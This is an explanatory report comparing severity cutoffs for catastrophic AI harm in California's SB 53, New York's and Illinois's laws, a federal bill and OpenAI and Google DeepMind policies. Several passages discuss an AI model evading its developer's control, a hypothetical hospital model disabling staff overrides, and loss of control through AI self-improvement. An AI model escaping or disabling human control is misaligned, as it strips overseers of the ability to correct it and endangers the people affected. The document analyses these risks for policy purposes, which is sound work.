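# Severity cutoffs for catastrophic AI harm and the serious harms below them

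## What is a severity cutoff, and what depends on it?

A severity cutoff is the amount of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, above which a law or company policy on AI treats an outcome as catastrophic or severe. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most capable AI models, sets the cutoff at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to AGORA's copy of the act, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a new model needs, sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

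Even on the lowest reading of OpenAI's wording (2,000 people, $200 billion), the company's cutoff is about 40 times California's in casualties and 200 times in money. A disaster that killed 400 people and destroyed $20 billion of property would be well above California's cutoff and far below OpenAI's.

Both cutoffs are recent, and OpenAI's may soon change. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). OpenAI's figure appears in an April 2025 version of its framework, and the company announced in August 2026 that it is rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

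### The five parts of a cutoff

Applying a severity cutoff takes more than the number people quote. It also requires knowing what to count, over what span of events to add it up, how the harm must come about, and how much the model must contribute to it.

A severity cutoff must first specify what to count. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together and property damage separately, with no rule for combining the two totals. An incident that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall just short of both cutoffs. OpenAI's monetary cutoff covers "economic damage", which is broader than property damage. A week of lost trade after a payments outage is plainly economic damage but only arguably a loss of property (although SB 53 extends "property" to intangible things).

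California's cutoff is an exact number, met at the fifty-first casualty. OpenAI's definition uses ranges, "thousands" and "hundreds of billions," so it is unclear whether 1,500 deaths would meet it.

The unit over which harm is added up matters at least as much as the amount, and is easier to overlook. It could be one incident, a campaign by the same attackers, or a whole year. SB 53 uses a single incident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center of $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024. That is more than sixteen times California's dollar cutoff, but it is the sum of 859,532 complaints, which average about $19,300 each. OpenAI's definition names no unit, but a separate test partly serves the same purpose, because the company tracks a danger closely only if the harm would be immediate or beyond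 remedy.

The next element is the pathway, which is how the model must contribute to the harm. SB 53 lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

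Finally, definitions differ on how much the model must contribute. Under SB 53 the model must "materially contribute", but the act sets no percentage, and its definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. OpenAI asks whether the outcome is "net new", meaning that it could not be brought about at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost with tools from around 2021 and no frontier AI. These tests can give different results. Suppose a model wrote most of the code for an attack that the same people could have mounted just as cheaply in 2021. The model contributed materially, on an ordinary reading of the phrase, but the outcome is not net new.

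### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

The same laws and policies contain other lines that are easy to mistake for a severity cutoff, partly because people call all of them "thresholds".

A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy requires safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra meets the Critical level because, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps. The finding rests on evidence of what the model can do and did not require anyone to have been harmed.

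The capability level still depends on the severity cutoff. For each field it tracks, OpenAI works out how severe harm could occur, then sets the level of ability at which such harm becomes meaningfully more likely. Google DeepMind combines the two steps. Its cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues observe that a model can therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

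A compute threshold depends only on how much computation went into training. The EU AI Act classes general-purpose models above $10^{25}$ operations as posing systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. SB 53 applies above $10^{26}$, counting any later fine-tuning. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that developers can measure and forecast early, and they would use it as a first filter. In SB 53 the compute threshold settles *who* has duties, and the severity cutoff settles *which dangers* those duties concern. A company whose models all stay below $10^{26}$ operations owes nothing under the act, however many people one of them might help to kill. (California's legislators saw this coming: their findings mention that smaller companies' models may one day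 pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.)

A risk threshold limits severity and probability together. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues sketch an equivalent for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A severity cutoff sets X but not Y. SB 53 uses the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a Y, and gives no figure for either.

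The difference is easiest to see in the formula that Anterola and colleagues use for the misuse of AI:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here $E[H]$ is the expected harm in a year from one type of attack, $N$ the number of attempts in that year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm from each success. A cutoff with a single-incident rule depends only on $h$. In an invented example, criminals try one attack once a year, with a 1% chance of success and $2 billion of damage if it works, so the expected harm is $20 million. They try a second attack 10,000 times a year, succeed one time in ten, and take $200,000 with each success, so the expected harm is $200 million. Only the first attack exceeds California's dollar threshold, although the second has ten times the expected harm.

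The cutoff may still be reasonable, because a society may have good reason to treat one enormous loss differently from many small ones with the same total. OpenAI defends its high bar as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. But this is a choice about which harms to look at first, and a harm's place below the cutoff doesn't indicate how likely it is or how much of it will occur in a year.

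Koessler and colleagues propose that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by capability. They stop short of basing decisions directly on risk because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and because a hard limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. But they also argue that fixing a limit in advance guards against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. Either way, someone has to fill in the X before the rest of the procedure can start.

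### What depends on the cutoff

SB 53 puts its cutoff in the definition of "catastrophic risk", a term that most of the act's duties use. A large frontier developer, which has annual revenue above $500 million and a model over the compute threshold, must publish a framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and uses outside assessors. The company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.

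So if a developer concludes that its model could help thieves take $50 million at a time, but never more, SB 53 doesn't require it to assess that danger or tell the public about it. Theft remains a crime, and the developer may still choose to study the problem.

Reporting after the event depends less on the cutoff. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, but also a loss of control over a model when it results in injury to a single person.

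Other provisions also depend on the definition. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the act protects employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, forbids materially false statements about such risks, and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation. These rules concern disclosure and whether a company follows its own published framework. Crossing the cutoff in an assessment does not by itself bar a company from releasing a model.

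OpenAI's cutoff has more direct consequences inside the company. Severity is one of five criteria for treating a capability as a "Tracked Category". OpenAI evaluates tracked capabilities before deployment and, above the "High" level, requires safeguards before release. The 2025 version dropped persuasion as a category because its risks did not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below the cutoff, so falling below it excludes a danger from this procedure, with its fixed levels and required safeguards, but not necessarily from OpenAI's other safety work.

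Without a stated severity cutoff, reviewers have to choose their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes reviewers who were checking a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and had no definition of "severe harm" from Google DeepMind. In the literature, they found a figure of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries in New York's RAISE Act, and a British government scale on which severe harm begins at 101 deaths. They settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or over a billion dollars. That seems reasonable, but other reviewers with the same two sources could have picked 50. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model crosses them, but without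 a stated cutoff they would agree only by chance.

### One attack, worked through the parts

Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to break into a railway's signalling system. Two trains collide, 12 people die, and the cost comes to $300 million.

SB 53 counts serious injuries equally with deaths, so if the collision also seriously injured 39 people, the total is 51 and the harm is above the cutoff. If there were no serious injuries, the attack falls short on *amount*, whether or not all of the $300 million counts. Wrecked trains and track count as property damage, but refunds for cancelled journeys probably don't. The attack would then fall short of OpenAI's figures by a factor of more than a hundred.

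Suppose the gang does the same to five railways over one summer. Sixty people die and the cost reaches $1.5 billion. Both totals exceed California's figures, but no single collision does, so the series fails on *unit*. This is arguable, because the act's definitions don't include "incident". One intrusion into software that all five railways share looks much more like a single incident than five break-ins weeks apart.

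If one collision had killed 60 people, the attack would meet SB 53's requirements for amount and unit. It would still fail on *pathway*, even with 6,000 deaths. SB 53's cyberattack pathway covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight, and the gang chose the target and directed the model at every step. The attack also involved none of the kinds of weapon SB 53 lists, and the model never escaped its user's control. OpenAI's framework gives the opposite result for the collision with 60 deaths. The attack fits its cybersecurity category, which covers help to human attackers, but the harm falls short on amount.

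The case would also fail if the model gave the gang only a passage from a signalling manual that anyone can download, because the exclusion for public information would apply.

These failures need different fixes. If California lowered its number to ten deaths, the original collision and each collision in the summer series would meet it. That change would not capture losses spread in small amounts across thousands of victims, for which legislators would have to change the unit. They would have to rewrite the list of pathways to include the attack that the gang directed by hand, which would stay excluded however low the number was.

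## What do California, New York and other states count as a catastrophic risk?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted nearly identical definitions of "catastrophic risk", and the main federal bill on frontier AI uses the same numerical cutoffs. California's SB 53 came first, and because the wording is so similar, a close reading of its text covers most of the other laws too. Several of its phrases are narrower than the usual one-line summary suggests, and a few are wider.

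### The risk, and the developer's part in it

The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the harm. AGORA's copy of the act lists those activities as development, storage, use and deployment. Because storage and use count, a company can create a catastrophic risk with an unreleased model, for example by keeping it on badly protected servers or using it for internal research.

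The act doesn't define "foreseeable". In law the word usually refers to what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected, so a developer can't make a risk unforeseeable by declining to look for it. But what a reasonable developer would have found depends on how much testing is reasonable. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test.

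"Material" appears twice, with a different meaning each time. A "material risk" is one that isn't remote or trivial, while "materially contribute" means that the model's help must be more than trivial. The published framework concerns capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, so the company has to decide whether its model could pose a material risk of materially contributing to a disaster. Two careful companies could easily disagree about the same model, and the act lets each define its own thresholds for deciding.

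### More than 50 people killed or seriously injured

Many summaries shorten this part to "50 deaths". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) is a staff analysis prepared for a hearing two weeks before the governor signed the bill. Its opening synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", though the full definition appears a page later. Gluck also uses "50+ deaths" as shorthand, next to a fuller version that includes serious injury.

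Shortening the cutoff to "50 deaths" changes what the law covers, because serious injuries also count. If someone released a nerve agent that killed 8 people and left 70 with lasting injuries, the 78 casualties would be well above the cutoff. A reader who knew only the shorthand would count the 8 deaths and think the attack had reached about a sixth of the cutoff.

Some summaries instead understate the cutoff. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft with the same amounts as covering "death or injury of more than 50 people", leaving out the word "serious". Under that wording, a gas leak that gave 51 people sore eyes would meet the cutoff.

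SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so it is unclear how serious an injury must be. Its rules on reporting incidents use two other phrases, "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury". The second gives some support for the view that "serious injury" also covers psychological harm, because it suggests the drafters added "physical" when they meant only physical harm. I wouldn't put much weight on this, though, because legislators amended the bill heavily in its last weeks and the variation may just be untidy drafting.

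### Does lost business count as lost property?

The monetary cutoff is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. "Loss of" covers stolen money, so if a model stole $1.2 billion from a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, the full amount would count. Destroyed data probably counts too, at whatever it was worth.

The act explicitly excludes one kind of financial loss, a fall in the value of equity. If an attack destroyed $200 million of a company's equipment and its market value then fell by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents.

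Lost business is harder to classify because the text doesn't mention it. If an attack stopped a carmaker's factories for six weeks, the company might spend $150 million rebuilding its computer systems and lose $1.9 billion in sales. The attack would exceed the cutoff only if the lost sales counted as a "loss of property".

There is a reasonable case that lost profits count as lost property. The drafters defined property broadly and excluded share value, and courts often infer from one listed exception that a legislature didn't intend others. The act must also be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". But sales that a company hoped to make are not property that it had and lost, in the ordinary meaning of the words. A share price is also largely the market's estimate of future profits, so it would be odd to exclude a fall in that estimate but count the lost profits themselves.

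The narrower reading seems more natural to me, but neither is safe to rely on. Legal commentary helps little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note on the Illinois version of the definition, shortens the phrase to "property damage" in a passing summary. That fits the narrower reading, but the firm doesn't argue for it.

Whichever losses count, they must arise from a single incident, and so must the deaths and injuries.

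### The three pathways

Even a harm that is large enough counts only if it arises from a model doing one of three things.

The first pathway is giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can apply even when a human is fully in charge and the model only advises. Gluck calls expert-level help a relatively high standard, and the act doesn't explain how to measure it. The pathway covers only these four kinds of weapon, so it wouldn't apply if a model helped someone build a very large fertiliser bomb, however many people the bomb killed.

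The second pathway, for what a model does without meaningful human oversight, covers cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", so the definition covers fraud. The list leaves out arson, kidnapping and killing by carelessness. If a model that set drug doses for a chain of hospitals killed 60 patients by mistake, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition, because a human who made the same honest mistake wouldn't be guilty of murder.

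(There is a puzzle in applying criminal law to a model at all. Murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind as well as on what the person did, and the act doesn't explain what state of mind to attribute to the imaginary human who takes the model's place.)

The third pathway is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. It requires no weapon and no crime, so it can cover harms that the second pathway misses. If the hospital model had also disabled the staff's means of overriding it, the same 60 deaths could count.

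In its analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a much wider range of dangers than these three pathways cover. It took three groups of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that come from many people relying on the same few models. One example of a systemic risk is a flaw in a popular model that causes failures across healthcare or finance. The definition would cover those failures only if the flaw also led to an attack, a listed crime or an escape from control.

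One of the other examples in the committee's analysis falls outside SB 53 for a different reason. In 2022 researchers altered a drug-design AI system to favour toxic molecules, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models above its compute threshold, so it doesn't cover a specialised system like this one, even though the system's output is closely related to the first pathway. The committee's example of a classroom exercise at MIT is a better match. Students used several chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens, along with protocols for making them, within an hour. General chatbots could be frontier models, but whether their help was "expert-level" would still be debatable.

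### What the definition excludes

The exclusion for public information applies if the information is available in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. Ruling out foundation models as sources is sensible, because otherwise each company could excuse its own model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

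The word "form" is open to some dispute. A model might collect facts from 40 scattered papers and turn them into one clear set of instructions for making a toxin. A developer would stress that every fact was already public, and a regulator would stress that the instructions weren't. I think the regulator would have the better argument, since the act refers to the form of the information as well as its content.

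The next exclusion covers lawful federal government activity, which would include lawful military use of a model. It doesn't cover state or foreign governments, or unlawful federal activity.

The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This exclusion adds very little, because such harm already fails the main test. It may be meant to reassure companies whose models run inside other firms' products.

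The act's chapter on whistleblower protection widens the definition by replacing "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee who warns of a catastrophic risk from one of a frontier developer's smaller models may therefore have legal protection, even though the company's published framework doesn't have to cover that model.

### What the fines punish

The definition determines what large frontier developers must cover in their frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk. A large developer can owe a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework, but causing a catastrophe is not itself a listed violation.

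A company whose model contributed to the deaths of 200 people would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had published everything required, followed its framework and reported the incident on time. A misleading statement, however, could lead to a $1 million penalty even if the model it described had never hurt anyone. Victims could still sue under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

The fine is also small relative to the revenue of the companies that might pay it. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the least a "large" developer can have, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, though repeated violations could add up to more. An early version of the bill had a $10 million maximum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The penalty does not reflect the size of the harm in the definition, which starts at a thousand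 times the $1 million fine.

California's definition of "catastrophic risk" is also likely to stay the same for some time. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The act also doesn't adjust the $1 billion cutoff for inflation. In New York and Illinois, agencies must publish annual reports that can recommend changes to any part of their states' acts.

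### How New York adopted California's wording

New York's legislature originally chose a different definition. The RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from the same four kinds of weapons or from crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She compromised with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, and signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that a second bill would make the agreed changes. That bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026).

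The second bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the original article. The new definition of catastrophic risk uses California's amounts, pathways and exclusions, and a separate section excludes loss of equity value. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's note, confirms that the two states use the same definition. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

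The amendment weakened the act's penalties, but it broadened the definition in some ways and narrowed it in others. An attack with 70 casualties is now large enough to count, which it was not before, and a model's escape from control is a new pathway. Gluck adds that the amendment removed a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that those activities be a "substantial factor" in it. The new standard, "materially contribute," is easier to satisfy. The amendment also narrowed the definition by requiring a single incident and replacing a broad class of crimes with California's short list.

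### Two uses of a cutoff in Illinois

Illinois became the third state to adopt the definition when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's thresholds, single-incident rule and pathways to harm. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

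Illinois adds an outside check on how companies use the term "material". From January 2028, large frontier developers must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The auditor can't settle what "material" means, but will see how the company has interpreted it, including in passages withheld from the public.

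Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February as SB 3444, would instead exempt developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their frontier models if they met certain conditions. As introduced, the bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in property." The harm must come from one of the four kinds of weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

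To get this protection, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so the bill mainly removes liability for negligence. The developer must also have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and have followed the protocol before release. This can be seen as a bargain in which companies publish their safety practices in return for protection from ruinous lawsuits. However, the publication conditions don't apply if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one that it has already evaluated in a similar way.

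The more serious problem is that a developer can gain protection from liability when the harm reaches the cutoff. Suppose a model's unsupervised conduct seriously injures 99 people. All of them can sue the developer under ordinary law. If it injures one more, and the developer has met the conditions, none of the 100 can hold it liable. In court, the developer would have a reason to argue that the harm was larger than the victims claimed. The bill also doesn't require the injuries to come from a single incident, so a developer might try to add together injuries from several events to reach 100. Leaving that requirement out of SB 53 would expand a company's duties, but here it would expand the company's protection from liability.

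OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026), which quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, which would not cover reckless or intentional harm. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that the bill had reached the Illinois Senate's committee on AI and social media by 18 February. It was still before the Senate when OpenAI endorsed it that spring.

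### The same amounts in Congress

California's cutoffs may also become the federal ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* calls its definition of catastrophic risk precise and cites a cutoff of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft largely followed the state laws' definition but had penalties of up to $1 million a day. A company that stayed in violation for a month could owe about $30 million, a much stronger incentive to comply than California's maximum for each violation.

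The sponsors then split the draft into several bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo identifies as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). The bill text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) keeps the draft's phrases "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially contribute", as well as both amounts.

It would also have licensed independent organisations review the largest developers' frameworks, governance and handling of detected risks, and judge whether these are adequate for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". SB 53 largely leaves the substance of safety measures to the company. The definition's vague wording would matter more under this review, because someone outside the company would have to decide what level of a "foreseeable and material" risk is acceptable.

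Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office told the outlet that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The three states that have enacted frontier safety laws already use the same severity cutoff.

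The table gives each definition and its latest reported status, up to September 2026.

| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Unit | Pathways | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Single incident | Expert-level weapons help; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | In force since January 2026 |
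| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damage | No single-incident rule | Weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | Same as California | Single incident | Same as California | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | Same as California | Single incident | Same as California | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
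| Illinois SB 3444 (limits liability) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in property | No single-incident rule | Weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention | Before the Illinois Senate in spring 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | More than 50 | Same as California | June draft largely followed the state laws | June draft largely followed the state laws | In House committee, September 2026 |

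## How do AI developers define severe harm?

Three states now use the same severity cutoff, but developers can set their own cutoffs in their policies or describe the harm without giving a figure. OpenAI has published three definitions since 2023 and currently uses two of them. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold gives no figure and refers only to harm "at severe scale".

California law slightly limits developers' freedom to set their own cutoffs. A company can keep a much higher cutoff in its own policy, but the framework it publishes under SB 53 must address harms that meet the state's cutoff. OpenAI wrote a separate document to meet this requirement.

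### From "many individuals" to thousands of people

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". The definition gave a rough range for economic damage but didn't specify how many people "many" meant. Forty deaths are "many" in ordinary speech, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that the word meant four thousand.

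In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI changed the term to "severe harm" and the human threshold to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, but kept the same monetary range. "Grave injury" is probably also narrower than the beta's "severe harm", which could have included lasting psychological damage or the loss of a home.

An attack on a chemical plant that killed 400 people and did $3 billion of damage would have counted under the 2023 wording, on any natural reading of "many", but it falls below both the casualty and damage thresholds in the 2025 wording. OpenAI made its definition clearer by adding a number, but also narrower for disasters that kill dozens or hundreds of people.

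OpenAI's reason for the high cutoff is to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. This has some merit, because the framework's procedure is expensive and can delay a release, and a team that had to run it for every danger to a few dozen people would have less time for engineered pandemics. But the reason doesn't explain the specific figure, since it would support a cutoff of $20 billion as well as one of $200 billion. A company could also give the largest risks the most attention by using several levels of severity, without excluding smaller harms from the procedure.

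OpenAI's wider safety work covers many of the harms below its cutoff for severe harm. The clearest example of what that work involves is a danger that the company moved across the cutoff.

### Persuasion, self-improvement and nuclear weapons

The beta framework tracked persuasion on a four-level scale. At "Medium", a model would be about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, which OpenAI thought would make it a significant aid to ordinary scams. At "Critical", it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and would be a powerful weapon for extracting secrets and interfering with democracy. OpenAI didn't express any of these harms in deaths or dollars, so persuasion already fit the 2023 definition poorly.

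OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in 2025 because the risk fell below its cutoff. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would no longer assess models for this risk before release. It would instead rely on its existing rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigating misuse after release.

The experts Goldman and Kahn interviewed disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to certain groups, such as children or people under authoritarian governments. But a safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle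 the problem, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

The anonymous researcher's defence differs from OpenAI's own. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability is that the risk must be measurable. If persuasion fails because nobody can measure it well, a better test could bring it back into the framework. OpenAI instead cites its definition of severe harm, which better testing would not change.

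OpenAI may also be applying the severity criterion unevenly. It still tracks AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to speed up AI research, and gives no figure for deaths or dollars there either. At the Critical level, it describes a danger that new capabilities would appear faster than its oversight could handle and that people might lose control of the system. OpenAI calls the consequences hard to predict and potentially beyond remedy. An uncontrolled AI system is plausibly more likely than a manipulated election to lead to thousands of deaths, but that judgement depends on a long and uncertain chain of events, and setting the cutoff at "thousands" doesn't make it easier.

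Nuclear weapons have the opposite problem. A nuclear explosion in a city would easily exceed the cutoff, yet version 2 moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the tracked group and into "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical levels for them. The company explains that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. So a danger has to be severe to get the framework's strictest treatment, but being severe isn't enough. (OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the five criteria.)

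### A second, lower line for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident.

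OpenAI therefore uses two severity cutoffs whose dollar amounts differ at least a hundredfold. The newer document states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. When publishing that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Some of the framework's safeguards do go beyond it, since the framework can require OpenAI to stop developing a model and SB 53 never requires this of any company. But the framework's severity cutoff leaves out a great many harms that California's includes.

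The two cutoffs are easy to confuse because both documents use the term "severe harm." In one, it means thousands of casualties, while in the other it includes an incident with 51 deaths. An employee who reads that a model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm has to check which document the sentence comes from.

OpenAI's newer document mentions only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries, so the nerve-agent attack with 8 deaths and 70 lasting injuries would fall below OpenAI's threshold. This probably has little legal effect, because the document elsewhere adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the word "including" allows for harms that the figures don't cover. In practice, though, people who build threat models from the paraphrase may look for ways a model could kill 51 people and focus less on attacks that mostly maim.

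In other respects, the Frontier Governance Framework is wider than SB 53. OpenAI's category of "cyber offense" also covers help to human attackers, which SB 53's cyberattack pathway does not. The railway attack with 60 deaths fell outside SB 53 because of its pathway and outside the Preparedness Framework because it caused too little harm. It would probably count under the Frontier Governance Framework, although a developer could dispute whether it was one of the "large-scale sophisticated" attacks the category describes.

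OpenAI also brings back persuasion in this document, under the name "harmful manipulation", most likely because the EU's code covers it. The category includes influence operations and election interference but has no scale of risk. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and still thinks monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it.

The table sets OpenAI's three definitions beside Google DeepMind's wording.

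| Developer and document | People | Money | Unit | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | "Many individuals" severely harmed or killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None stated | Range for money, words for people |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None stated | Ranges for both |
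| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 fatalities | $1 billion of property damages or losses | Single incident | Close paraphrase of SB 53, in a compliance document |
| Google DeepMind, cyber threshold | No figure | No figure | None stated | Words: "severe scale" |

### How a harm becomes a capability threshold

OpenAI can't test in a laboratory whether a model would cause $200 billion of damage, so it has to translate the severity cutoff, in several steps, into a description of what a model can do.

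OpenAI staff start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system (or how it might misbehave on its own) and how that would lead to severe harm. They then identify which ability would make that harm meaningfully more likely and define it as a capability threshold. They choose automated tests and set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, approves the threat models and reviews the test results. It can ask for slower studies by experts before it makes a judgement, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

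OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each field it tracks. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could introduce unprecedented pathways. The two levels therefore share a severity cutoff and differ in whether the pathway to harm is new.

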